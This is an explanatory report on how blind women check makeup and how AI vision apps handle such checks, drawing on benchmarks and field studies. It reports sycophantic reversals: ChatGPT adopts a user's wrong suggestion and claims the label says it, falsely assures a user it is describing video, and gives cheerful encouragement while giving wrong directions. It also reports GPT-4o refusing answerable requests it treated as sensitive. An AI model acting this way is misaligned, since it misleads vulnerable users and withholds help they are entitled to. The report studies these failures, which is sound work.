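| Placement | "Is this the right position for blush?" | A view of the whole face |
| Symmetry | "Is everything applied evenly?" | Both sides of the face in the same light |
| Quantity | "How do I know how much is on the brush?" | A look at the brush before she uses it |
| Blending | "Is it blended properly with my other makeup?" | A sharp close-up |
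| Instructions | "Can you walk me through applying eyeliner?" | Knowledge of how to do it without sight |
| Technique | "Is there a better way to apply this?" | A view of her applying it |
| Tools and products | "What brush is best for this task?" | Product knowledge |
| Mistakes | "Is lipstick on my teeth?" | A photo with her teeth showing |
| Overall check | "Can you check if anything needs adjustment?" | A list of things to look for |

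Users most often asked whether a step had worked, which is also the question an app can most easily answer with a vague confirmation. "Is it applied properly?" doesn't mention a place or a standard, so the app can reply "yes, it looks great" without saying anything specific about the makeup. "Is lipstick on my teeth?" is much less open to a vague reply because it has a definite answer. If Lu's results carry over to today's models, naming the teeth also makes the model more likely to detect what is on them.

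A photo of the finished face comes too late for several of the other questions, such as how much powder is on the brush. The women wanted to catch mistakes during a step or right after it, but they disliked constant interruption. One said she didn't have time to use technology well while doing her makeup. She would have had to put down the brush, pick up the phone, take a photo and listen, perhaps with foundation on her fingers.

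The women mostly agreed on what a good answer contains. They wanted to know, in a few words, which spot was off and how to fix it. They wanted the answer to account for the look they were after, since one woman may want a bold eye and another no visible makeup at all. They also wanted it to be honest. The participant who insisted that someone tell her when she was doing her makeup wrong added, "I'm not gonna dissolve." She also pointed out that makeup that looks fine at home may look different in a dark restaurant, so even a correct approval applies only to the light in the photo.

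### What fingers can and cannot check

Makeup artists told Li and colleagues that professionals use touch too, because fingers warm the product and feel where it is going. They praised one participant for tapping her foundation on, which one artist called a professional trick. They recommended creams over powders, which are harder to feel and control. Fingers can detect wetness, thickness, texture and temperature, and they can find a cheekbone or the edge of a lip.

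None of that includes colour, so blending is difficult. Well-blended blush fades gradually into the skin. If it stops abruptly, a sighted person sees a line, but the skin on either side may feel the same. One artist said blending was the hardest thing for blind users because they can't rely on bone structure for it in the same way. A woman can use her cheekbone to work out where to put the blush, but not to check where the colour ends.

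Symmetry is hard to check by touch for the same reason. Some people in the videos and interviews for *It Feels Like Taking a Gamble* counted brush strokes to keep the two sides even. Counting equalizes the number of strokes but not the amount of powder on the brush, which women in both studies found hard to judge.

Blind makeup wearers commonly do extra work to be safe. Some blind YouTubers said they blend more than sighted people do to make sure it is done, and a participant in the later study said she overblends too. Others skip the risky steps. Only five of Li and colleagues' 15 participants regularly wore eyeliner. One said she had no idea whether her line was straight, and another avoided eyeliner because the stress wasn't worth it for an everyday look. Fourteen wore lipstick or gloss. "I feel my lip and glide," said one, who called it the easiest thing.

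Ingber found the Estée Lauder app most reliable on lipstick, which many women need the least help with because they can already apply it by feel. It was much weaker on foundation, where a woman has to judge colour and blending over the whole face.

One of the artists also thought that a participant clearly understood her routine but that some of her products weren't the best fit, and mentioned matching her foundation shade. Touch can't detect a poor shade match, and neither can this app, since it doesn't match shades.

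### Where human helpers fall short

A sighted person can see all of this but may not know what to look for. One interviewee in *It Feels Like Taking a Gamble* called Be My Eyes and got a volunteer who had no background in makeup and no vocabulary for describing it. She also complained of dishonest feedback and wished the service would choose volunteers to suit her needs. Someone who has never worn contour can confirm that there is colour on a cheek but may not know whether it looks muddy. A volunteer's kind "you look lovely" is too vague to answer that question, as is the app's "looks great".

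Family and friends know more about the woman's taste, but she may have to consult them through a phone. Three interviewees found it difficult to check makeup over video calls. One, who called her mother on FaceTime when nobody was at home, struggled to bring the right part of her face into view. The camera also adjusted its exposure to the light, so her face looked a slightly different colour on her mother's screen. However good her mother's judgment, she is working from the same kind of picture that an AI app would get. A relative in the same room is a much better second check than one on a video call, because they can walk around, turn on a light and look at the chin.

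Sighted help can also be hard to get when people want it. Li and colleagues' participants used more products and bolder colours for weddings and parties, and nine of them often wanted a sighted person's help. One said she does her makeup alone for the supermarket but asks for help before a wedding because she wants it to look perfect. There is usually someone to ask at a wedding, but sighted help was often limited for professional occasions, which several of the women felt demand more precise makeup.

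## Tests of vision models for wrong confirmations and failure to abstain

A blind woman getting ready for a job interview may have only an app to tell her whether her makeup looks even. The makeup trials are too small to show how often such apps are wrong or why, but researchers have tested the same kind of model on thousands of other pictures. The results suggest several weaknesses, each of which could lead an app to say that makeup looks even when it doesn't.

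### How a photo becomes an answer

*Are We There Yet?* (2026) explains that a vision-language model joins a *vision encoder*, which turns a picture into numbers, to a large language model, which writes text. Suppose a woman photographs her face and asks, "Is it even?" The software typically shrinks the photo, and the encoder divides it into small squares and converts each one into a list of numbers. The language model receives these lists along with her question and the app maker's instructions, which she never hears. It then writes its reply one word or word fragment at a time, favouring those its training makes likely to come next.

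Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they produce that text the same way. The process doesn't require a model to compare her left cheek with her right, or to check her face section by section as Estée Lauder's app does. If approval is the most likely reply to a photo and question like hers, the model will probably give it.

Fine detail can disappear when the software shrinks the photo. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, limited their test pictures to 1,024 pixels on the longest side. If a phone photo is 4,000 pixels tall and the user's face fills half its height, shrinking it to that limit leaves about 500 pixels for the height of the face, or one for every 0.4 mm of skin. A 1 mm fleck of mascara would be two or three pixels wide. A slight difference in shade along the jaw might survive the shrinking but barely change the encoder's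 numbers. Blur and bad framing also remove detail when the photo is taken.

Vision models also learn what pictures usually show, and they can answer from that instead of from the picture they are given. Lai and Huang tested six models on 499 pictures that contradict common sense, with questions whose obvious answer was wrong. Given only the picture and the question, the models scored between 8.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 56.3% (Gemini 2.5). GPT-5.1 scored 26.3% on these pictures and 64.0% on ordinary ones. Lai and Huang chose the questions to be misleading, so the error rates are higher than they would be in daily life. But a face missing makeup in one patch looks very much like a finished one, so a model relying on what pictures usually show would tend to call it finished.

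The wording of a question can lead a model to make a mistake. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a test built on questions with false assumptions, includes one about the position of a licence plate that isn't in the picture. The model wrote in its reasoning that there was no plate, but because the question called for a position, it gave the position of the most plausible substitute. A user could cause the same kind of mistake by asking which eye has the neater eyeliner when it has rubbed off both.

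Training can also favour the wrong reply. After a model has learned from large amounts of text and images, developers usually train it further on sample answers and on people's preferences between answers. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, suggest that this stage overwhelmingly rewards giving an answer, even when the picture doesn't support one. People who rate answers also tend to favour agreeable ones, according to earlier research summarised in *SycoPhantasy* (2026). That paper examines small models that give pictures unjustifiably high marks and support them with reasoning that lacks visual evidence, which is close to an app telling a user "looks great" without good reason.

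### Photos and videos taken by blind people

For years, most tests of software that answers questions about pictures used tidy photos and artificial questions. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (Gurari, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of more than 31,000 spoken questions that blind people recorded about photos they had taken with a phone. Crowd workers supplied ten answers to each question. Many of the photos were poor, and often the picture didn't contain the answer. Crowd workers found about 28% of the questions difficult to answer, according to *BLaVe-CoT* (2025).

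*HalluPrism* (2026) tests models on 4,319 examples from VizWiz, partly because many of the photos are blurry, badly framed or incomplete.

Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), from the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh, built a broader test around what users said they needed. Their study, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, began with a questionnaire for 106 people with varying degrees of visual impairment, 87% of whom used AI for visual help or would do so. Their uses included choosing outfits and judging the consistency of food. Inaccuracy was a major complaint, and respondents often said they struggled to check whether an answer was right.

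The team then gave 13 freely available models five subtests, although not every model could do every task. The table shows the lowest and highest scores out of 100. The scales differ between tasks, so a 70 for captions doesn't mean the same as a 70 for questions.

| Subtest | Task | Models | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | Describe photos taken by blind people | 10 | 71–81 |
| Photo questions | Answer VizWiz questions in English | 10 | 40–76 |
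| | Answer them in 34 other languages | 10 | 17–45 |
| Braille | Transcribe sentences from an image | 8 | 2–74 |
| Objects in video | Name everyday objects | 7 | 52–70 |
| | Name assistive devices | 7 | 21–44 |
| Video questions | Describe an object, such as its colour | 7 | 56–78 |
| | Say where an object is | 7 | 46–64 |
| | Recognise that the video can't answer the question | 7 | 8–18 |

The last row bears most directly on false reassurance. The team wrote 882 questions about 98 videos that blind and low-vision people had filmed, and some of the questions concerned things that weren't there. One was "What does this parcel say?" The correct response was that the video didn't contain enough information, but a model answered "Amazon". That is a reasonable guess about a parcel, so the error is hard for a blind user to catch.

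A model that described things well didn't necessarily abstain when it couldn't answer. LLaVA-Video had the highest score on descriptive questions, 78.2, and the lowest on unanswerable ones, 7.7. An app that describes a user's clothes well might therefore fail to tell her when it can't see her chin.

Karamolegkou and colleagues also instructed the models to express uncertainty where needed. Some improved only slightly, and others began to decline questions whose answers were in the video. A makeup app that declined most questions would avoid false reassurance, but people would probably stop using it.

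Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told a science news site that the models answer the hardest questions most confidently (Hildebrandt, 2026, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*). The published scores don't establish this, because they measure accuracy, not confidence. The models were small, with at most 11 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and all are older than the models companies offered in late 2026.

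### Newer models rarely decline on their own

Newer models have the same weakness on a stricter test by He and Chen, which used unedited photographs and 300 questions, half of them unanswerable. They removed questions whose wording showed whether they were answerable. In just over half of the unanswerable questions in their full collection, the relevant area was too small or unclear. In 44% it was hidden or not visible, and in 11% it was outside the frame. Some questions had more than one of these problems. All three can affect a selfie taken to check makeup.

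The researchers first asked the models each question directly, as a user would. Separately, they asked whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image, and told the models to reply only yes or no. The table gives results for six of the 11 models, ordered from older to newer within each group.

| Model | Declined unanswerable questions when asked directly | Judged them unanswerable when asked about the image | Judged answerable questions answerable |
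|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B (open) | 0% | 60% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (open) | 19% | 90% | 77% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open) | 22% | 86% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 99% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12% | 89% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 97% | 77% |

Models have improved since LLaVA-v1.5, which almost never declined, but the best of the 11 still answered more than three-quarters of the questions it should have declined. Progress seems to have stalled in at least one family, since Qwen3.8 did no better than the earlier Qwen3.6, which declined 23% of those questions. The three commercial models are their makers' smaller, cheaper versions, so a flagship model might do better.

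Questions about colour, texture and the condition of things are the closest to a makeup check. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined 26% of the unanswerable questions of this kind, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-mini declined only 2%.

The second way of asking produced far better results, so the models can detect at least some of the gaps in a picture. He and Chen found further evidence of this in two small Qwen models. A simple classifier could use the models' internal activity just before they answered to tell answerable from unanswerable questions, with a score of about 91 out of 100. The models themselves declined only 13% and 19% of the unanswerable ones, so this information seldom affected their replies.

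Asking a model whether the picture is good enough can lead it to reject questions it could have answered from the picture, as the last column shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected 62% of these answerable questions. GPT-5.4-mini combined the two abilities much better, scoring about 90% on each, so the problem isn't inevitable.

Training can also improve a model's decisions about when to answer, though perhaps only for familiar kinds of question. He and Chen trained a small Qwen model to decide whether to answer before writing its reply, which raised how often it decided correctly from 57% to 86%. On two other collections of unanswerable questions, the trained model was right only 57% and 55% of the time, compared with 53% and 51% for the untrained model. A developer who trained a model to decline questions about distant signs therefore couldn't assume that it would also decline questions about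 a shaded jaw.

### Agreeing with a false statement

People often tell an app what they have just done, as in "I've blended my foundation down to my neck. Does it look even?" The first sentence may be false, and a sycophantic model will tend to agree with it.

Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026), in *Talked Out of the Truth*, measured how often a user's wrong claim makes a model change a correct answer. They drew questions from four image collections: clock faces, medical pathology images, mathematical figures and photos used to test for stereotypes. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly without pressure, then asked them again with a wrong answer added in one of five forms: a plain statement, a belief, a confident conviction, a claim of authority or an appeal to what other people think. In a separate version, the pressure came in a second message, after the model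 had given the right answer.

| Model | Adopted a plainly stated wrong answer | Average over all five forms | Average when pressure came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| Grok 4.2 | 53% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 40% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79% | 43% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 67% | 60% | 54% |

When the statement came with the question, a plain statement had the worst effect on four of the five models. This is a problem for makeup checks because a plain statement is also the most natural thing to say. A woman could mislead the model just by mentioning that both sides match, without insisting or claiming expertise.

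Some of these reversals may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second attempt. But chance can't explain why GPT-5.4-mini adopted 79% of the plainly stated wrong answers and only 18% of those stated with conviction. The reversals began in the models' reasoning, before the final answer. When Islam and colleagues gave the models back the reasoning the models had written without pressure, 79% of the wrong answers on the mathematical figures changed back to the right one.

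Reading a clock or a pathology slide is harder than noticing lipstick on teeth, and a model may be more likely to agree with a user's mistake when the image is hard to interpret. Subtle foundation errors are also hard to judge, so these rates may apply better to foundation checks than to lipstick checks.

In Lai and Huang's experiment, GPT-5.1's accuracy depended heavily on how a false description was worded. On pictures that contradict common sense, adding a false description cut its accuracy from 26.3% to 7.9%, despite an instruction to trust the picture. When another model rewrote the false descriptions for 100 of those pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 68%. The other five models did better with the original false text than with the picture alone, perhaps because the false text came with the instruction to trust the picture. A single sycophancy score for a model can therefore mislead.

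A false assumption can also persist through a whole conversation. Ma, Lu and colleagues (2026) test for this in *FPCO-Dialog*, using ten-turn conversations that first refer to a picture accurately and then repeatedly misdescribe something in it. Across 20 models and 1,080 pictures, they found large and persistent differences in how often models corrected the mistake.

These studies use different pictures and kinds of pressure, so they can't show a trend over time. Models from 2026 still often gave in to pressure, though the rate varied widely between models. A blind user may not be able to choose which model her app uses, and the app's maker can change it without her noticing.

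### When "yes" is the easier answer

Some models tend to answer yes to yes-or-no questions, such as "Is my makeup even?", whatever the picture shows. The usual test for this is POPE, a 2023 benchmark described in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026). Its questions have the form "Is there a refrigerator in the image?" In each set of 3,000 questions, the object is present half the time. In the hardest set, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside things in the picture, such as a refrigerator in a kitchen.

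*CAST* (2026) gives a full count for an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on the set that asks about common objects:

| | Model answered yes | Model answered no |
|---|---|---|
| Object present | 1,360 | 140 |
| Object absent | 274 | 1,226 |

The model wrongly answered yes for 18% of the absent objects and no for 9% of those present. *CAST* cites a common explanation that most of the question-and-answer examples used in training had positive answers.

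In a makeup check, the effect of this bias depends on how the user phrases the question. A wrong yes is false reassurance if she asks, "Is it even?", but a false alarm if she asks, "Is there a bare patch?" Suppose that the error rates above applied to makeup and that 30% of her makeup jobs had a flaw. A yes to "Is it even?" would leave an 8% chance of a flaw. A no to "Is there a bare patch?" would leave a 5% chance, but 18% of her good jobs would set off a false alarm. The real figures could be much worse, because makeup is harder to judge than the presence of a refrigerator, but a bias towards yes would still shift the errors in the same direction.

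Some newer models are also biased towards answering "yes". *VaPR* (2025) reports this bias in Qwen2.5-VL and other models on NaturalBench, which pairs similar questions and pictures so that a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. Training the models on preferred and rejected answers reduced the bias, and they then answered "no" more often than "yes".

The bias may also arise inside the model. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) traces it to the late stages of processing, where the model gives too much weight to the developer's instructions. Shifting that weight elsewhere greatly improved yes-or-no answers on NaturalBench but did little for questions with choices labelled A and B.

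Newer models aren't clearly free of bias towards yes or no, and they aren't all biased in the same direction. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested text-only models and found that some were strongly biased towards yes and others towards no. He and Chen found a bias towards no in a vision model, Claude Haiku 4.5. When they asked it whether pictures were good enough to answer the questions, it said no about 80% of the time, although half the pictures were good enough. A user can't tell from one answer which way her model is biased.

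### Missing mistakes while someone works

The women in Li and colleagues' study wanted an app to catch mistakes during a step, which requires it to track the task as it happens. *GuideMe* (2026) tests this ability with 2,458 videos of cooking, handling objects, daily activities and fitness exercises. The model gives an instruction, processes video of the person following it, and should correct any error it detects.

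The models tested include Google's Gemini, ByteDance's Doubao and the open model Qwen3-VL. They gave instructions reasonably well but did much worse at detecting and correcting errors. An app built on one of these models could guide a user convincingly through applying winged eyeliner and then approve a crooked line.

*GuideMe* is the first benchmark to combine these tasks across several kinds of activity in live video, so no earlier scores show whether the gap has narrowed. Models trained specifically to find mistakes are making some progress. In *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026), a single model that identifies, locates and assesses each step detected mistakes, particularly slips, more accurately than separate components for each job. However, the videos are filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing the task, so the camera can show her hands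 in a kitchen but not her own face.

Mistakes are hard to detect partly because people can do most tasks correctly in more than one way. *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025), a review, points out that most video datasets assume the person is doing the task correctly. Software trained on them may learn what a task usually looks like but not what it is for, so it can detect that something is unusual but not whether it is wrong. GPT-4 may have had this problem with the smudged eyeliner in Lu's test photo.

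### What a score leaves out

None of these tests measures whether a model can judge makeup. None of the scores above compares lighter with darker skin either, so they can't show whether a woman with dark skin gets more wrong approvals than a woman with light skin. Some of the stereotype questions that Islam and colleagues used come with photos of real people, but they test assumptions about those people, not whether their foundation matches their skin.

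Real-life questions are also much less evenly split between answerable and unanswerable than benchmark questions. He and Chen made half of their questions unanswerable so that they could measure abstention precisely. If only one in 20 of a user's photos leaves out what she needs, a model that never abstains will give her unfounded answers far less often than it does on the benchmark. But if she has trouble aiming the camera and half her photos cut off her chin, the benchmark's proportions may be about right for her.

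A high score doesn't always mean a model can interpret pictures. Two of the models that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested had been trained on VizWiz data, and these scored highest on its English questions. Models also repeated errors in the dataset's reference answers. One reference answer wrongly gave "blanket" for a blank CD, and two models gave the same answer in several languages. This suggests that the models remembered the dataset, which wouldn't help with a new photo of someone's face.

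Researchers usually test a model directly, while a user reaches it through an app. The app adds its own instructions, may shrink or compress the photo, and may ask for another if the first is too dark. These steps could make the answer better or worse than the benchmark score implies. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* warns that the method of extracting a yes or no from a model's output can also affect a POPE result. A small difference between two published scores may therefore come from the extraction method rather than the models.

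A benchmark also scores only the model's answer. If a model replies that it can't see a blind user's chin, He and Chen's test counts that as a success. The user still has to work out whether to raise the phone, lower it or hold it further away, and she may take several more photos without getting her chin into the frame. If she gives up, she at least knows that nobody has checked it.

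## Field studies of everyday questions and live video help

A benchmark test ends when the model replies, but a person at home then has to act on the reply, for example by deciding whether to eat some cheese or throw it away. Four studies have followed blind and low-vision people as they used AI apps for everyday tasks. None is about makeup, but participants asked similar questions, such as whether a shirt was clean, a sausage was cooked or a part was in the right place.

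### Accurate descriptions, unreliable answers

Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, asked 13 blind people and seven people with low vision to keep a two-week diary of their use of an AI app. All 20 had used Seeing AI or Be My AI before. Commercial apps don't give researchers usage data, so the team built its own app, VisionPal, modelled on Seeing AI. The user took a photo, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask questions about the photo in a chat. A short survey followed, covering the user's satisfaction, their trust in the information and what they had wanted to know. Between October and December 2024, the participants used the app 551 times and completed the survey 446 times.

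VisionPal ran on an August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told the model to keep its description to one sentence and include what a blind person would probably find useful. They gave it no instructions about how to answer questions or when to express uncertainty.

The team then compared the app's output with the photos. The first descriptions were very accurate: 505 of them (91.8%) contained no invented detail, 41 contained one, and only four contained more. Participants went on to ask questions in 375 of the 551 entries. They asked 626 questions altogether, and the researchers judged that the photo held enough evidence to answer 549 of them. On those 549, the app did much worse than on descriptions:

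| What the app did | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 311 | 57% |
| Left something out but stated nothing false | 35 | 6% |
| Mixed true and false information | 43 | 8% |
| Gave only false information | 79 | 14% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored the question | 4 | 1% |
| Failed to reply for technical reasons | 18 | 3% |

Only 56.6% of the answers were fully correct, and 22.2% contained something false. Excluding the questions that got no answer raises the share with something false to 26%.

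All 59 refusals were to questions that could be answered from the photo, so they didn't make the app safer. Most of the refused questions were requests to read text aloud (28) or identify a person or object (15), and the model often seems to have treated the content as too sensitive. When text was actually unreadable, the model tended to give a confident answer. The table omits these cases because it covers only answerable questions.

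Describing an image is easier than answering a question about it because a description can keep to the obvious. The researchers took marks off a description only for false details, not for omissions, so "A wedge of cheese on a plate" would lose none even if the cheese were mouldy. A question requires an answer about a detail that the user has picked, often one too small for the description to include. Task verification also depends on such details. "A smiling woman in red lipstick" could be a flawless description of someone with no foundation on her chin, so the 91.8% is weak evidence that an app can tell her whether her foundation is even.

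Some of the follow-up questions checked whether a task had been done correctly, such as whether a face mask was on properly. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues use a broader category of verification questions, which also includes whether a photo showed two men. The app answered 68.3% of these 104 questions correctly. That isn't high, since such questions often take a yes or no answer and random guessing would get about half of those right. The other 31.7% includes refusals and technical failures as well as wrong answers, and the paper doesn't separate false reassurance from false alarms. As with the imaginary app that approved every makeup job, the score can't show that the app is good at finding flaws.

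The app did worst on text, which was also what people asked about most. It gave answers containing false information to 34.6% of the 156 requests to read or interpret text and graphics. The errors were small and plausible, such as a medicine dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg or the wrong cooking time for a ready meal. The app did better on visual features, such as the colour of a shirt, answering 77.1% of those questions correctly. The evenness and blending of makeup are also visual features, but they are usually much subtler than the colour of a shirt.

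### Trust ratings and the mouldy cheese

On average, participants rated the information 3.76 out of 5 for trust, between "somewhat trustworthy" and "trustworthy", and 4.13 for satisfaction. They gave one of the two lowest trust scores in 26 of the 446 completed entries. Each rating covers a whole entry, and in many entries the user heard an accurate description and asked no questions, so a high average doesn't prove that trust was misplaced.

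Low trust scores typically followed a mistake that the user discovered at once, by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One participant with low vision wanted to know if his cheese was still fresh, so he asked the app whether there was any blue mould on it. The app replied that there was "no visible blue mold on the cheese", but a friend nearby looked and found some. The participant gave the answer a low trust score. Without the friend, he might have given it a high one and eaten the cheese.

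A tendency to say yes can't explain this error, because the reassuring answer was no. The word "visible" doesn't make the answer much safer, because if the mould was on the side facing away from the camera, the answer was true of the photo but still gave false reassurance about the cheese. Turning the cheese over and taking another photo would have been a useful check, but the reply included no such suggestion.

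The case also suggests that the accuracy figures miss some misunderstandings. The researchers could check answers only against the photos, so if a photo hid a flaw and nobody mentioned it, they couldn't know that the user had been misled. They learned about the mould because a friend happened to be there.

Users can discover some errors without a friend's help. The app told another participant the wrong seat number on a plane, which caused confusion during boarding, and he gave it the lowest satisfaction score. A passenger soon discovers this kind of error, but a blind user may not notice that their foundation is uneven.

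Ratings by goal fit the same pattern. People were more often dissatisfied or distrustful when they wanted text read than when they had other goals. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to unpredictable refusals and to the app sometimes reading a label in full and sometimes summarising it. Text was also where the app made the most mistakes, but users can't hear that a dosage is wrong the way they can hear a refusal.

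One 25-year-old participant gradually stopped cross-checking the app's answers as the accurate ones added up. The researchers describe this as a relationship in which verification becomes less necessary. Checking less is reasonable if she relied on the app for descriptions, which were nearly always right, but riskier if those descriptions led her to trust its answers to her questions too. She also could have counted an answer as accurate only if she had some way of knowing that it was.

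Users' trust broadly followed the quality of the descriptions. In an earlier diary study by members of the same team, an app with an older captioning model described only 32% of scenes as a person would, and its users were sceptical and fairly dissatisfied. GPT-4o's better descriptions received higher ratings. The gap between descriptions and answers therefore matters more than it did with the older app, whose users had heard enough bad descriptions to be wary. The researchers recommend nine behaviours for such assistants, which they hope will close the gap.

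### Appearance was a small part of daily use

Participants were trying to understand their own appearance in only 2.3% of use, after an adjustment to keep the heaviest users from dominating the figures. That would be about a dozen of the 551 entries. The true share may be somewhat higher, since the goal was unknown in 22% of use. The researchers' examples are checking whether a mask was on properly and whether clothes matched, which depend less on taste than most questions about looks.

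The small number of entries about appearance may understate how much blind people care about how they look. Participants knew that researchers would see their photos, which may have discouraged selfies. GPT-4o also handled appearance inconsistently. It repeatedly refused to tell one woman about gender or eye colour, yet two other participants got information about their own appearance without trouble. Someone who is refused the first time she asks about her face may not ask again. A dozen or so entries are also too few to establish an error rate for appearance, let alone for makeup.

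The participants were also experienced users, and each contributed between five and 62 diary entries. The researchers had told them not to make critical decisions based only on the app. If they followed that advice, the diary would understate how much people overrely on the app in ordinary life.

### Silence, agreement and encouragement on live video

Live video could in principle help users catch mistakes while they are still applying makeup, as the women in Li and colleagues' makeup study wanted. Chang and colleagues tested ChatGPT's live video mode, which OpenAI released in December 2024, with six blind people and two with low vision. Each participant spent two hours in unfamiliar surroundings with two researchers, who had prepared nine scenarios. Four involved handling objects, such as sorting spray bottles by brand and scent. The other five involved places, such as finding an umbrella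 in a room, locating a lift, or describing the surroundings so that a taxi driver could find them.

ChatGPT did well when the object stayed still and the answer was in view. It correctly identified the chocolate bar with the most cocoa. When glare hid a label, it told the user to tilt the bar away from the light, confirmed that this had worked and read the label. A photo app would have needed a new picture for each attempt.

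ChatGPT did badly at describing things without being prompted. One man asked it to tell him when the main label on a spice bottle came into view as he rotated the bottle. ChatGPT agreed, but said nothing while he turned it all the way round. Every participant tried to get continuous descriptions, and none succeeded. One woman ended up asking "Do you see the umbrella?" 18 times. Another participant said he suspected ChatGPT wasn't describing anything new as he moved the camera. It assured him that it could see the video in real time and would describe what it saw, but it stayed silent when he panned around the room.

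The man with the spice bottle knew it had a label, so he could tell that the silence was a failure. Someone who asks an app to warn her when her blush becomes uneven has no such clue, so she'll probably take silence for approval.

ChatGPT also used general knowledge to fill in details the camera didn't show. A woman showed it two seasoning bottles, with the ingredients out of view, and asked what was in them. It listed what such seasonings usually contain instead of asking her to turn the bottles. When she asked it to check the label, it gave nearly the same list and asked whether she could read it herself. Another participant was facing a wooden door, and ChatGPT told her the lift should be behind it. It admitted that it had assumed this from typical building layouts, but only after she questioned the answer.

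Asking ChatGPT again can make its answer worse. A woman was holding two spray bottles, both scented with ruby grapefruit, and ChatGPT identified them correctly. She asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, and it replied that if that was on the label, that was the scent. When she asked what was on the label, it told her the scent was "definitely peppermint citrus". She asked where the grapefruit had come from, and it apologised for having misspoken.

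A user who has no other way to check an answer will naturally ask, "Are you sure?" Here the question also suggested a wrong answer, which ChatGPT accepted and then reported as printed on the label. Her next question was neutral, but ChatGPT still didn't return to the correct answer. By then the conversation contained her suggestion and ChatGPT's agreement with it. A woman checking her makeup could similarly lead an app to withdraw a correct approval by asking, "Are you sure there isn't a gap by my ear?" or a correct warning by asking, "Are you sure it isn't just the light?"

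Bad directions in a cheerful voice were the most worrying combination for safety. ChatGPT told participants things such as "You're doing great! Keep going" while guiding them the wrong way, and a person walking towards a goal can reasonably take "keep going" as confirmation of the route. One participant said the voice tricks people into thinking they are dealing with a human being, which gives them a "false sense of security" about everything it tells them. He said he would rather have no information than misleading information.

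OpenAI displayed a warning telling users not to rely on live video for navigation or for decisions affecting health or safety. But the warning disappeared quickly, and screen readers, the software blind people use to have a phone's display read aloud, couldn't detect it.

The study doesn't measure how much people over-relied on ChatGPT, and several participants were openly wary of it. One said she would always put her safety above convenience, and the man who spoke of false security used his hearing alongside the app's directions. Participants also encountered the app's mistakes in quick succession with two sighted researchers beside them, and a user alone at home would discover fewer. The study involved eight people in scenarios the researchers chose, so it shows that these failures happen in realistic use, but not how often.

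### Photos sent to confirm a step

People who assemble a product need to know after each step whether they have done it right, and researchers can check the result by inspecting the product. For *Lost in Instructions* (2026), Padma Reddy, Balasubramanian and colleagues interviewed 15 blind people about following product manuals, then watched seven others do it. The seven used the manuals and their preferred AI apps, mostly Be My AI and Seeing AI, and sometimes ChatGPT. They had to assemble part of a desk organiser and a ring light, and to set and then troubleshoot a lamp timer and an alarm clock. The researchers gave them about four times as long as sighted people had needed.

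Only one attempt succeeded without help from the researchers, when a former carpenter assembled the ring light in 10 minutes. The paper reports a completion rate of 2.4%, which matches one success in 42 if setting a device and troubleshooting it count as separate tasks. Experienced AI users wrote precise questions and beginners wrote long, rambling ones, but both groups got few steps right, with no measurable difference between them. Experience with the job itself did help, since the carpenter also completed three of the four steps on the organiser, but it didn't help him with the timer or the clock.

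Participants often sent photos of a part or a half-finished assembly to ask whether they had it right. Of the tasks in the four studies, this is the closest to photographing a face and asking about foundation. Participants had to retake many photos because a hand was in the way, the focus was poor or the product was out of frame. Seeing AI and Be My AI sometimes warned that a picture was cut off without explaining how to fix it. Even when a photo was usable, the reply often didn't answer the question. Someone who asked whether a part was the manual override switch might hear that the image showed a person holding a timer. This reply is as uninformative as "looks great", but it doesn't sound like confirmation.

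The researchers classed 64% of all the AI responses as hallucinated. These included instructions for a different step, which participants usually noticed and corrected by asking again. Other errors were harder to recover from, such as describing a locking mechanism that didn't exist or telling the user to listen for a click that never came. The 64% isn't comparable with the 22.2% of false answers in the diary study, because the definition is broader and the task much harder. The apps had to combine a manual, a photo of the product and the user's current step, which is also harder than answering a question about a single face.

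The imaginary click is a particular problem because it undermines a check that doesn't depend on sight. A user can verify an app's answer by listening or feeling for the cue it describes, but only if that cue is real. If it isn't, she may undo a step she had done properly. One interviewee kept running her hands over a device to find a button that wasn't there. "You start doubting yourself instead of the instructions," she said. An invented cue is a false alarm, like the instruction Paige got from an app to keep correcting foundation that was already even.

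Touch could mislead people too. A man assembling a utility cart first thought a part fitted. When things began to feel wrong, he called a Be My Eyes volunteer, who told him he had made a mistake, and he had to start again.

In the interviews, only two of the 15 people deliberately photographed the same page with several apps and acted only if the answers agreed. Twelve started with one app and switched if its instructions were incomplete or confusing, which gave them no reason to switch when an answer was clear and complete but wrong. The remaining people relied on Be My AI alone, and one said he believed it would work for this task because it had worked well for him on others. Lee and See warned against this, since trust should be specific to the task the machine is doing.

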